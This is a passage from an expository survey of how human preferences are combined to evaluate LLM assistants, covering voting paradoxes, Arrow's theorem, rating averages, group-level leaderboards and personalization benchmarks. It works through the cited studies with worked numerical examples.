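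A Bradley–Terry leaderboard would hide the cycle. Each model wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same strength. A reader would see a three-way tie and might conclude that users don't care which model they get, even though users split two to one on every pair.

Gordienko and colleagues treated the measures as the voters. They searched sets of three measures and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in a large benchmark. It is less clear how often real users' preferences form a cycle. If three people ranked three assistants at random, their rankings would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6% of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with independent random preferences, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into separate groups of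 three, each with its own chance of a cycle. With three voters and 30 assistants, there are ten groups, and the chance of a cycle in at least one is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. Real users don't choose at random, and most like accurate answers, so cycles should be much rarer than this.

Some patterns of taste prevent cycles. Suppose assistants differ only in reply length, and each user has an ideal length and likes an assistant less the further its replies are from it. Majority voting among an odd number of users then always gives a consistent ranking, with the favourite of the user whose ideal length is the median at the top. Gordienko and colleagues tested whether their measures followed a pattern of this kind, and in 41% of the combinations of models and measures, the pattern held in all 57 subjects. But if users also disagree about tables, jokes and speed, their preferences may not follow such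 a pattern.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into an overall one:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
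- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone puts C.

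The theorem is that, with two or more people and at least three alternatives, no procedure satisfies all five conditions.

Majority voting does not always produce an ordering. Most leaderboards do, but they give up independence, meaning that the order of two assistants can depend on which others are tested. Suppose three users rank three assistants A, B, C, and two users rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, by three votes to two. The Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, puts B first with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. If the evaluator removes C from the test, A comes first, although no user has changed their mind about A and B, and every user ranked C below B.

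This also happens with real models. On a history test, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average position for accuracy, time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was the least accurate model but was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place for speed but left GPT-3.5 where it was, and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects. Ranking by average win rate has the same weakness, because it gives the same order as the Borda count. Someone choosing between two assistants should therefore look at direct comparisons between them, if there are enough, as well as their places on a leaderboard.

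### Averaging ratings from different people

Arrow's theorem applies to procedures that use only rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an evaluator can escape it by collecting scores or grades. A ranking shows only that Cara prefers B to A, whereas her ratings may also show how strongly. But combining the ratings raises a different problem:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
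|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 |
| Cara | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.7 |

B has the higher average, although two of the three users prefer A. That result is reasonable if the choice matters four times as much to Cara as it does to Ana or Ben. But if Cara uses the whole scale while Ana and Ben stay near the middle, B may win only because of how she rates. An evaluator who averages the scores assumes that a step on the scale means as much to Cara as it does to Ana, and the ratings can't confirm that. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

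In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) draw on earlier work by Craig Boutilier to conclude that average ratings reflect people's preferences only if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the score for each. In translation, an evaluator can come close to this by showing every rater a correct translation and a wrong one. There is no single best story or chat, so this method doesn't carry over to open-ended conversation.

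Averages can mislead even with one rater. Suppose Ana values replies on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but has to report a whole number, and always rounds up. Assistant X gives two replies worth 2.9 each, and Y gives one worth 2.1 and one worth 3.1. X is better on average, 2.9 to 2.6, but Ana reports 3 and 3 for X and 3 and 4 for Y, so Y wins 3.5 to 3.0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that such rounding can reverse a preference only when two systems are close, but developers often compare a new version with one that is only slightly worse.

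Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking people to judge the systems directly. Ninety crowd workers read stories by a person and by four sizes of GPT-3, then estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another. The average estimates supported all five results that the researchers expected from earlier work, such as larger models writing better stories. Ratings from 1 to 5 supported only two. The ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the gaps were not statistically significant. The ratings also placed the largest model above the human writer, although earlier research had found that people couldn't tell the two apart. Percentages are easier to average than ratings but, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, they do not show how much better one system is. Like win rates, they can also hide disagreement between two groups of people.

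### Hidden groups in pooled votes

Companies often train a single preference model on many people's choices and use it to score responses or train an assistant. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what such a model learns when people's preferences differ and the data doesn't record who made each choice. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count if it has unlimited votes, with equal numbers for every pair. It would therefore rank B first in the example with five users, although most of them prefer A to B.

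Votes also leave out how much each group gains or loses. Suppose an assistant can either give a plain answer, worth 0 to everyone, or add a long explanation. There are two groups of equal size:

| | Value of the explanation to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average | Votes for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Case 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

On average the explanation helps users in case 1 and harms them in case 2, but the votes are identical. No method can distinguish the two cases using only the votes, however many votes the evaluator collects.

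When the groups are unequal, the larger one can outvote a smaller one that has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is slightly annoying to 80% of users (−1) and very valuable to the other 20% (+10). Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, but users vote four to one against it, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever feels most strongly, so giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always a mistake.

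The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the three users who prefer A pretend to like C better than B, A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4, so A wins. Tactical voting is harder on Arena, where voters don't know which model is which.

An evaluator can sometimes detect hidden groups without identifying anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that gives each response a range of values instead of a single one. They tested it on choices between responses, some made for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. When they trained it on only one kind of choice, differences between the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they mixed the two kinds, this fell to 53%. Such a drop is a sign that people are judging by different standards, but it doesn't show who they are or what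 they want.

### Reporting results by group

To find out who disagrees, the evaluator has to record something about the people who vote. PRISM (Kirk and others, 2024), the dataset Eldagla and colleagues used, includes such information, and later projects have recruited balanced panels. The largest of these is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, with similar numbers from each of 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two of 28 unnamed models for at least three turns, and then said which model was better overall and on four separate qualities.

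Petrova and colleagues gave each model one strength score that applied to all users, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. They then weighted the groups by their share of the population to produce an overall score. This weighting can change which assistant wins. Suppose an assistant wins 70% of its comparisons with people under 35 and 40% with older people. In a panel with equal numbers of each, it wins 55%. If only 30% of the population is under 35, the weighted figure is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%.

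Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and second and tenth among Britons in the same age groups. Rank changes can exaggerate differences in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate and a tiny change in strength can move such a model several places. Magistral Medium's drop from second among younger Britons to tenth among older ones is harder to dismiss.

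*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, found much less variation with age, and its rankings were broadly consistent for people between 25 and 64. The models may have been too similar for age to matter much. About two thirds of them had strengths within 0.15 logits of zero, and a model at the top of that range would beat one at the bottom only 57% of the time. Results for the youngest and oldest participants looked different, but those groups supplied only 192 and 97 evaluations. Even if all 97 had compared the same two models, the win rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. An evaluator who reports results by group should therefore print the number of judgments beside each result.

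A group result is still an average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes annotators of whom 60% prefer direct responses and 40% prefer more caveats. A model trained on their pooled choices would be direct with everyone. That would suit the majority and fail only the other 40%, so the example doesn't match the paper's comparison of pooled training to making one size of shoe for all humans, which fits no one well. Any age group could be split in the same way, so a 60-year-old who likes caveats may be no better served by a ranking for people over 55 than by an overall ranking.

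### Publishing the spread, and adjusting for style

Publishing the full distribution of ratings takes very little effort and can show a split that the average conceals. In the chatbot conversations studied in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, the average rating works out at 3.7, but 44% of the ratings were 5 and 22% were 1 or 2. Only 18% were 4, the rating closest to the average.

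The average also depends on who is in the sample. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports YouGov data from the United Kingdom for March to July 2026. Among current and former users together, Claude had a net satisfaction score of 56.2, Gemini 46.5 and ChatGPT 46.0. But ChatGPT scored 63.7 points higher with current users than with former ones. If current users had made up 10 percentage points more of its sample, ChatGPT would have scored about 6 points higher, clearly ahead of Gemini, without anyone's opinion changing. People who dislike an assistant also tend to stop using it, so the score among current users doesn't reliably predict how much a newcomer would like it.

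Evaluators can also adjust leaderboard scores for style by adding features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. They then estimate how strong each assistant would be if all of them wrote in the same style. Suppose assistant A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 logits, and A's responses are one standard deviation longer. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, for the average Arena user, this much extra length adds 0.39 logits to an assistant's lead. After the adjustment, A has almost no lead, and its predicted win rate is about 50%.

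The adjustment stops an assistant from ranking higher by padding its answers. However, it also removes credit when a longer answer may have won because it contained more useful information. It also removes only the average effect of style across users. Users are almost evenly divided over tables, so the average weight for tables is small, and adjusting for them would barely change the ranking even though many users care about them. Publishing both the raw and the adjusted scores lets readers see how much of an assistant's lead depends on style.

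### When one score is enough

People sometimes agree so closely that combining their judgments into a single score loses almost no information. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.97, and the lowest for any pair was 0.94. The answers covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing, but they all came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. A model that small makes many obvious mistakes, such as wrong sums, and even people with very different tastes can agree that these deserve low scores.

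In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of stories by much stronger models. Two readers chose the same story 52% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The average agreement coefficient, which works like kappa, was 0.07, ranging from 0.02 for narrative complexity to 0.19 for empathy. One reader preferred the stories by models trained for step-by-step reasoning in 80% of the pairs, and another in 37%.

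The study attributes the disagreement to readers weighing the stories' qualities differently. For six of the seven readers, at least one quality was a fairly good guide to which story they preferred overall, but this could also be a halo effect. All seven agreed on three of the 60 pairs, which the study takes as a sign that they could recognize a clear difference. But coin tosses would produce unanimous agreement on three or more pairs about 7% of the time. Better evidence comes from an earlier study that used the same five qualities to rate stories by people and by models of very uneven ability. The average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60 in that study, compared with about 0.27 for the newer stories.

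Agreement between users depends on both the quality being judged and how much the responses differ. People tend to agree about correctness, about whether a reply follows an explicit rule, such as a required level of politeness, and about serious failures of any kind. They agree much less about conciseness, humour, emotional effect and overall preference between two competent replies. As assistants improve and obvious failures become rarer, a larger share of comparisons will involve these less agreed-upon judgments.

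An automated judge can hide this change. In the story study, an LLM judge chose the reasoning model in 98% of the pairs, while the readers gave it 55% of their votes.

Users may see no difference between assistants on some qualities. In HUMAINE, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test trust or safety. A meaningful score for these qualities would require conversations in which they matter, such as one asking for advice about a serious decision.

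A company buying one assistant for 500 employees who disagree needs a single score that combines their judgments, and it has to decide how to combine them. Suppose everyone gives assistant A a 4, while 400 people give B a 5 and the other 100 give it a 1. B has the higher average, 4.2 to 4.0. B is a sensible default if the employees who dislike it can easily switch to something else, but if everyone has to use the same assistant all day, the company might reasonably choose A.

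## Judging an assistant for one particular user

If the company chooses assistant B, an employee can't tell from the average score whether they will be among the 100 who dislike it. They could try both assistants for a week, but every employee would have to repeat this for each new version. It takes less effort to collect some information about a person once, in a user profile, and use it to score responses on their behalf. The profile can be a written description of the person's needs and tastes, or a set of weights that a program learns from their choices.

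### How people test assistants for themselves

Many people already "vibe-test" language models, trying them on their own tasks and judging the answers by their own standards. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about this practice in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Nearly all had technical backgrounds and used AI every day. Of the 51, 82% had vibe-tested models, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working. Vibe-testing is probably less common among ordinary users, since people who volunteer for a survey about testing AI are likely to be interested in the subject.

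The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. In one from Tom's Guide, the tester asked for an explanation that used cooking terms and that a non-technical reader could follow, then compared how clear and familiar the answers felt.

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that people personalize both their requests and the standards they use to judge answers. Requests differ in the type of task, how much background the user gives and how strictly they specify the answer, among other things. The standards include clarity, tone, reliability and how much mental effort an answer demands. A typical benchmark uses the same questions and standards for everyone.

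### Turning a description of a user into a test

Itzhak and colleagues built a program that imitates this kind of testing for coding questions:

1. A language model turns a short description of the user into a profile. The profile records how the user tends to ask for things and how much they care about each quality of an answer, from 1 to 5.
2. A language model proposes changes that would make a benchmark question sound more like this user, then rewrites the question in the user's voice.
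3. A further check confirms that the new question has the same goal and the same correct solutions as the original.
4. Two assistants answer the question, and the program runs their code on the benchmark's tests. If only one solution works, that assistant wins.
5. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the two answers on seven qualities from the user's point of view. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever answer comes first. The program weights the verdicts according to the profile and picks a winner.

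For the experiments, the researchers wrote four profiles themselves: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. The beginner's profile gives a weight of 5 to clarity, 5 to human-likeness and 2 to fitting the user's workflow. The advanced developer's profile weights the same qualities 3, 1 and 5. Suppose one answer is clearer and more human-like, the other fits the workflow better, and they tie on everything else. The first answer wins 10 to 2 for the beginner, and the second wins 5 to 4 for the developer.

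The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, on 100 basic Python problems.

| Wording of the question | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 3% to 77%. Neutral rewording had little effect, so the reversal must come from the information about the user that the rewriting added. Both models solved about 94% of the original problems, so a test of correctness alone would have shown little difference between them.

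### Why the beginner's preferred model changed

The judges used the beginner's profile throughout, and only the question changed. GPT-5.1 often gave a short answer that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-style answers. A beginner who types the bare question is better off with GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-5.1 can also give a clear explanation when the question asks for one. The right figure for a real beginner depends on how much they say about themselves when they ask.

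Rewriting the questions also made the four users' results more alike. GPT-5.1's win rate ranged from 1% to 91% with the original wording, but only from 43% to 77% with the personal wording. The range narrowed for two of the study's three other pairs of models. Some of the users' apparent differences in taste may therefore have been unstated wishes, which an assistant can satisfy once it knows about them.

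The numerical weights had little effect. When the researchers weighted all seven qualities equally, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner was still 73%, though the judges continued to see the beginner's description. Adding one to three words to the original question, for example to ask for a "simple" function, raised the win rate from 3% to 16%.

The size of the reversal depended heavily on which model rewrote the questions. When Qwen3-32B rewrote them instead of GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge, the beginner's figure was only 40%. Itzhak and colleagues think the change of judges is a likely reason, but it can't explain the whole drop. In the main experiment, the three judges averaged 77%, and one of them, Qwen3-14B, gave 72%. Even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time, the third judge, GPT-OSS-20B, must have chosen GPT-5.1 about 59% of the time, so the average without GPT-5.1's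 votes would still have been at least 65%. The different rewriting probably explains the remaining drop of about 25 points. An evaluator who has a user's real requests should use those instead of questions that a language model has rewritten to sound like a beginner's.

The researchers also built two profiles from public material and tested them on 25 problems. For a beginner who had posted on a Reddit forum for Python learners, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 68%, much as it did for the invented beginner. For a YouTube channel about advanced programming, it rose from 28% to 53%, whereas it fell from 91% to 58% for the invented advanced developer. The channel explains things simply for its audience, so its profile combined expert knowledge with a preference for tutorials. So a label such as "advanced developer" can be a poor guide to what someone wants.

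Six graduate students checked some of the LLM judges' verdicts by comparing answers from a profile's point of view. On the original questions, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89% of the time. On the rewritten questions, these figures fell to 40% and 50%. However, there were only eight rewritten comparisons, and the students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. The check supports the LLM judges on the original questions but is inconclusive for the rewritten ones, and the reversal depends on those. The students were also outside raters who had to guess what an invented person would like. The study covers only single coding questions, so its results may not apply to tasks such as planning a holiday or choosing a present.

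### Following preferences the user has revealed

Someone who uses a personal assistant for months reveals many preferences and expects the assistant to remember them. An evaluator can test whether it does by placing a preference in a conversation and later asking a question whose answer should depend on it. RealPref, a test of this kind introduced in *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 100 invented users. Each has ten preferences, plus three more that an assistant should be able to infer from those ten.

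One invented user avoids routine gym workouts because they bore her, and prefers spontaneous activities such as dancing at community events. RealPref can reveal a preference like this in four ways:

- The user states it directly in one message.
- The user mentions it explicitly during a longer conversation about something related.
- The user hints at it, for example by wondering how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day.
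- The user reveals it through experiences over several conversations. She first asks for help with a fitness routine, and later reports that joining a flash mob was more fun than any gym session.

The evaluator can surround these clues with unrelated conversation. The full history ranges from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At the end, the user asks how she could stay active in her free time.

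An LLM judge gives the answer three scores from 1 to 5, for awareness of the user's preference, how well the suggestions fit it, and general usefulness. The fit score depends on the kind of preference. An answer that suggests nothing of the kind the user prefers gets a 1 if the user accepts only that kind, and a 3 if the user merely likes it. On 100 answers, the judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.88 with a person's.

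Guo and colleagues also wrote a multiple-choice version, which was too easy. A model that saw the question and the four options but not the conversation chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For the user who dislikes gyms, three options describe a regular workout and one describes a dance event, so the right answer stands out. When a question asked about only one option, the same model was right 54.6% of the time without the conversation, close to the 50% expected by chance. Anyone who writes such a test should first run it without the user's history to find out how much a model can guess.

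With the history included, models generally did worse when users implied their preferences instead of stating them, and worse as the history grew longer. Both declines were clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which had scored highest. When users revealed their preferences through experiences, GPT-5 mini answered 82% of questions about a single option correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 68%. A one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences often helped as much as more resource-intensive methods, though less so with the longest histories.

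Like LifeSim, RealPref can mark an inference as correct only because its users are invented. One of them likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional makeup, and the test treats her dislike of formulaic blockbusters as a correct inference, although a real person with those tastes might love such films.

The user's preference is also relevant to every RealPref question, and the top awareness score goes to an answer "consistently centered on the preference". An assistant could therefore score well by mentioning the user's dislike of gyms at every opportunity, even though this would soon annoy her.

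### When an assistant should ignore a preference

Suppose a user who loves music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that searches its memory for anything about music will find this preference and may recommend fast tracks. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a test called RPEval to catch such mistakes. It gives a model a request and a preference, and asks how the preference should affect the answer:

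- Ignore: it should have no effect.
- Support: the answer should include suggestions based on the preference alongside general ones.
- Dominate: the answer should contain only suggestions that follow the preference.

Language models generated the requests and preferences. People then checked more than 1,000 of the pairs and at first agreed on about 92% of them. The final test contains 953 pairs. The table shows how often each model chose correctly, and how often people did when they answered without seeing the labels.

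| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but GPT-5 was right in only 12% of the "ignore" cases, so it regularly used preferences it should have ignored, even though it had been instructed to consider whether they applied. In a harder version with several preferences at once, people judged every preference correctly in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 2%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

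Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. This is true of the three larger models in the table, but the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst.

People's high scores suggest that they largely agree about when a preference applies, even though their preferences differ. An evaluator could therefore use the same labels for every user who has a given preference. Real requests are probably less clear-cut than the test's, because the researchers generated each preference to fit one of the three labels and settled disagreements before finalizing the test.

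The researchers also had an LLM judge rate how serious the errors in written answers were, from 0 to 5. Models rarely overlooked a relevant preference. More often, they limited an answer to the user's known tastes when general suggestions would also have been welcome, or included suggestions the user didn't need.

Feng and colleagues reduced these errors with a method that considers how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference applied. Someone who wanted lively music to fall asleep to would probably have said so. Grice described similar reasoning, in which a listener works out what a speaker means from what they chose to say. With several preferences per request, the method raised the share of correct decisions from 40% to 52% and reduced the average seriousness of errors from 3.5 to 2.5.

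### Learning a user's weights from a few choices

Ana may not know that she likes formal replies, or may not think to say so, but her choices can reveal it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, developed a way to learn such tastes from a few pairwise comparisons. Their program gives response y to request x this score for user i:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y)

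Each φ is a score for one quality of the response and is the same for every user. Each λ is the weight user i gives that quality, and j is the number of qualities. The difference between two responses' scores gives the probability that the user chooses each one, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose there are two qualities, detail and formality. Reply A scores 2 for detail and 1 for formality, and reply B scores 1 for detail and 2 for formality. If Ana's weights are 1 for detail and 0 for formality, her weighted totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, so she should choose A 73% of the time. If Ben's weights are −1 and 0.5, his totals are −1.5 for A and 0 for B, so he should choose A 18% of the time.

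The program learns the qualities from the choices of many users who have judged the same pairs of responses, so nobody has to specify them in advance. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the qualities it had learned, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Using more than about six qualities brought little further improvement.

For a new user, the program only has to estimate the weights. For each question, it shows the pair of replies for which the user's choice is most uncertain. If Ana has already picked the longer reply three times, another question about length would add little information, so the program might test formality instead. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

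With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the personal weights predicted choices better than a single scoring model for everyone. The gain was 10–15% in AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate two outcomes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, language models simulated the users and made their choices. In one of the two datasets, each simulated user had two of fourteen possible traits, such as a preference for long or short answers. Such simple, consistent tastes are easier to learn than most people's. Eldagla and colleagues used real people's choices and found no benefit from personal weights.

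The other dataset included real participants' written instructions for how an assistant should behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary responses 62% of the time. Responses based on weights learned from five answers beat them 77% of the time. This suggests that a few choices can be more informative than a written description, but a language model judged these comparisons too.

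Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices. The program learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and one adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a plausible range of 57% to 77%.

This test involved real people and very little data from each, but the adapted answers may have won because they suited a taste nearly everyone shares, such as a preference for detail. The researchers could have checked this by showing each volunteer some answers adapted for someone else.

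### Answers that use a person's own memories

People can judge a personalized answer best when they asked the question themselves and the assistant uses facts about their lives. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of this kind with 87 participants. They used a prepared prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month.

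For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote two answers, one with nine of the participant's memories and one without any. Participants saw the answers side by side, without being told which was which, and said which they would rather receive. The researchers had selected the questions for which memories made the largest difference, so in everyday use the two answers would usually be more alike. The researchers also varied how strongly the assistant's instructions encouraged it to use the memories. After quality checks, 821 judgments remained.

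| Instruction to the assistant | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Participants did not consistently prefer answers with memories, and they chose them least often when the instructions pushed the assistant to use the memories. Preferences also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred answers with memories from Claude (48% to 37%) and GPT (44% to 35%), but preferred Gemini's answers without memories (60% to 31%).

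One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memories, the assistant had to ask what "them" meant. With memories, it inferred that the participant meant a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested watching one film per evening. The participant slightly preferred that answer.

Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer that used memories suggested starting at noon, when the participant was usually most productive. The participant much preferred the other answer, which said to start at "your best-focus time" and gave a fuller plan. Neither participant gave a reason, but the assistant needed the memory to understand the first participant's question, while here it used the memory to add a detail the participant could easily have supplied.

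### LLM judges of personal fit

The researchers then tested whether automatic judges could predict the participants' choices in the 291 pairs where a participant had said that one answer was much better.

| Method of prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always choose the answer without memories | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2, asked which answer the user would prefer | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with written criteria | 59.6% |
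| Model trained on participants' choices | 72.8% |

With 291 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so even the better LLM judge was not clearly ahead of the rule that ignores the answers. GPT-5.2's confidence was also little help in spotting its errors. On a scale from 1 to 100, it averaged 77 when the model was right and 74 when it was wrong.

When asked which answer the user would prefer, GPT-5.2 chose the one that used memories 67% of the time, while users chose it 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the memories in its input and may have treated any use of them as a sign of a better answer. Results from Skywork, an automatic scoring model, fit this explanation. It chose the answers that used memories 81% of the time when it had the memories in its input, but only 20% of the time when it didn't. Its accuracy was below 60% either way. An evaluator who gives a judge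 model a user's profile should therefore check whether the model simply rewards answers that mention it.

In the 291 pairs, participants more often preferred GPT's and Claude's answers with memories, and Gemini's answers without them. A person who always guessed this way, without reading the answers, would have been right 187 times (64%), more often than either LLM judge. This rule has an unfair advantage because it comes from the same choices it predicts. Still, it suggests that the judges missed something basic about how well the different models used memories.

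To build the trained model, the researchers had a language model suggest criteria based on participants' choices. They then scored each pair on 12 features and fitted weights to predict the choices. They tested the model only on people whose choices were not used to train it. In a final fit to all 291 pairs, the number of headings and the length of the answer had the largest weights, followed by how relevant the memories were to the question. The model also favoured answers whose assumptions about the user were supported by the memories. Accuracy was 67.0% without the memory features and 62.5% with only those features. On the quarter of pairs where the model was most confident, it was right 89% of the time.

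The trained model uses the same weights for everyone. Its input includes a user's memories, but nothing about whether that user likes headings or long answers. Its improvement over the LLM judges therefore came from learning what people in general want from an answer that uses their memories. The study can't show how much personal weights would add, and an average of three or four clear choices per participant was too little data to learn them.

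### How predictable a person's choices are

Even someone who knew Ana's taste perfectly could not predict all her choices, because she might choose differently on another day. Three days after the first session, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

This test–retest agreement is not the highest accuracy that a predictor can reach. Suppose that on each pair, a person has a usual preference and each choice independently matches it with probability 0.8. Two choices agree if both match the usual preference or neither does:

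0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

This equals the agreement in the study. A perfect predictor would always name the person's usual preference and be right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is higher than the repeat agreement because the prediction is fixed and only one choice can vary, rather than two.

The trained model's 72.8% comes from clearer preferences, which participants repeated more reliably. When they had first said that one answer was much better, they chose the same side again in 34 of 46 comparisons, or 73.9%. For slight preferences, they did so in 17 of 29, or 58.6%. If a is the repeat agreement and every pair is equally noisy, a perfect predictor would be right with probability

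p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For an agreement of 73.9%, p is about 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* says the model's 72.8% approaches the repeat agreement of 73.9%, but under this assumption the model could still improve by about 12 percentage points.

There would be much less room for improvement if the inconsistency were concentrated in the difficult pairs. Suppose people always make the same choice on 48% of pairs and choose at random on the other 52%. They would repeat 0.48 + 0.52 / 2 = 74% of their choices. A perfect predictor would be right on all the consistent pairs and half of the random ones, which is also 74%. The ceiling is therefore between 74% and 85% for the clearer preferences, and between 68% and 80% for all pairs. These ranges assume that people were equally consistent in both sessions, and they are uncertain because they are based on only 75 repeat choices by ten people.

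An evaluator can decide whether a personal profile is worth building by comparing a general model's accuracy with the ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach. Suppose the best possible predictor of Ana's choices would be right 80% of the time. If a model trained on other people's choices is right 73% of the time, learning her individual taste can add at most 7 percentage points. If the general model is right only 55% of the time, learning her taste can add up to 25 points.

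Asking Ana about each pair more than once would give the evaluator a more reliable record to test against. If each of her choices matches her usual preference with probability 0.8, the majority of three choices matches it with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A perfect predictor would then agree with the record about 90% of the time instead of 80%. This assumes she makes each choice afresh, so the evaluator should leave enough time between sessions for her to forget her earlier answers.

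## Checking that what users like also helps them

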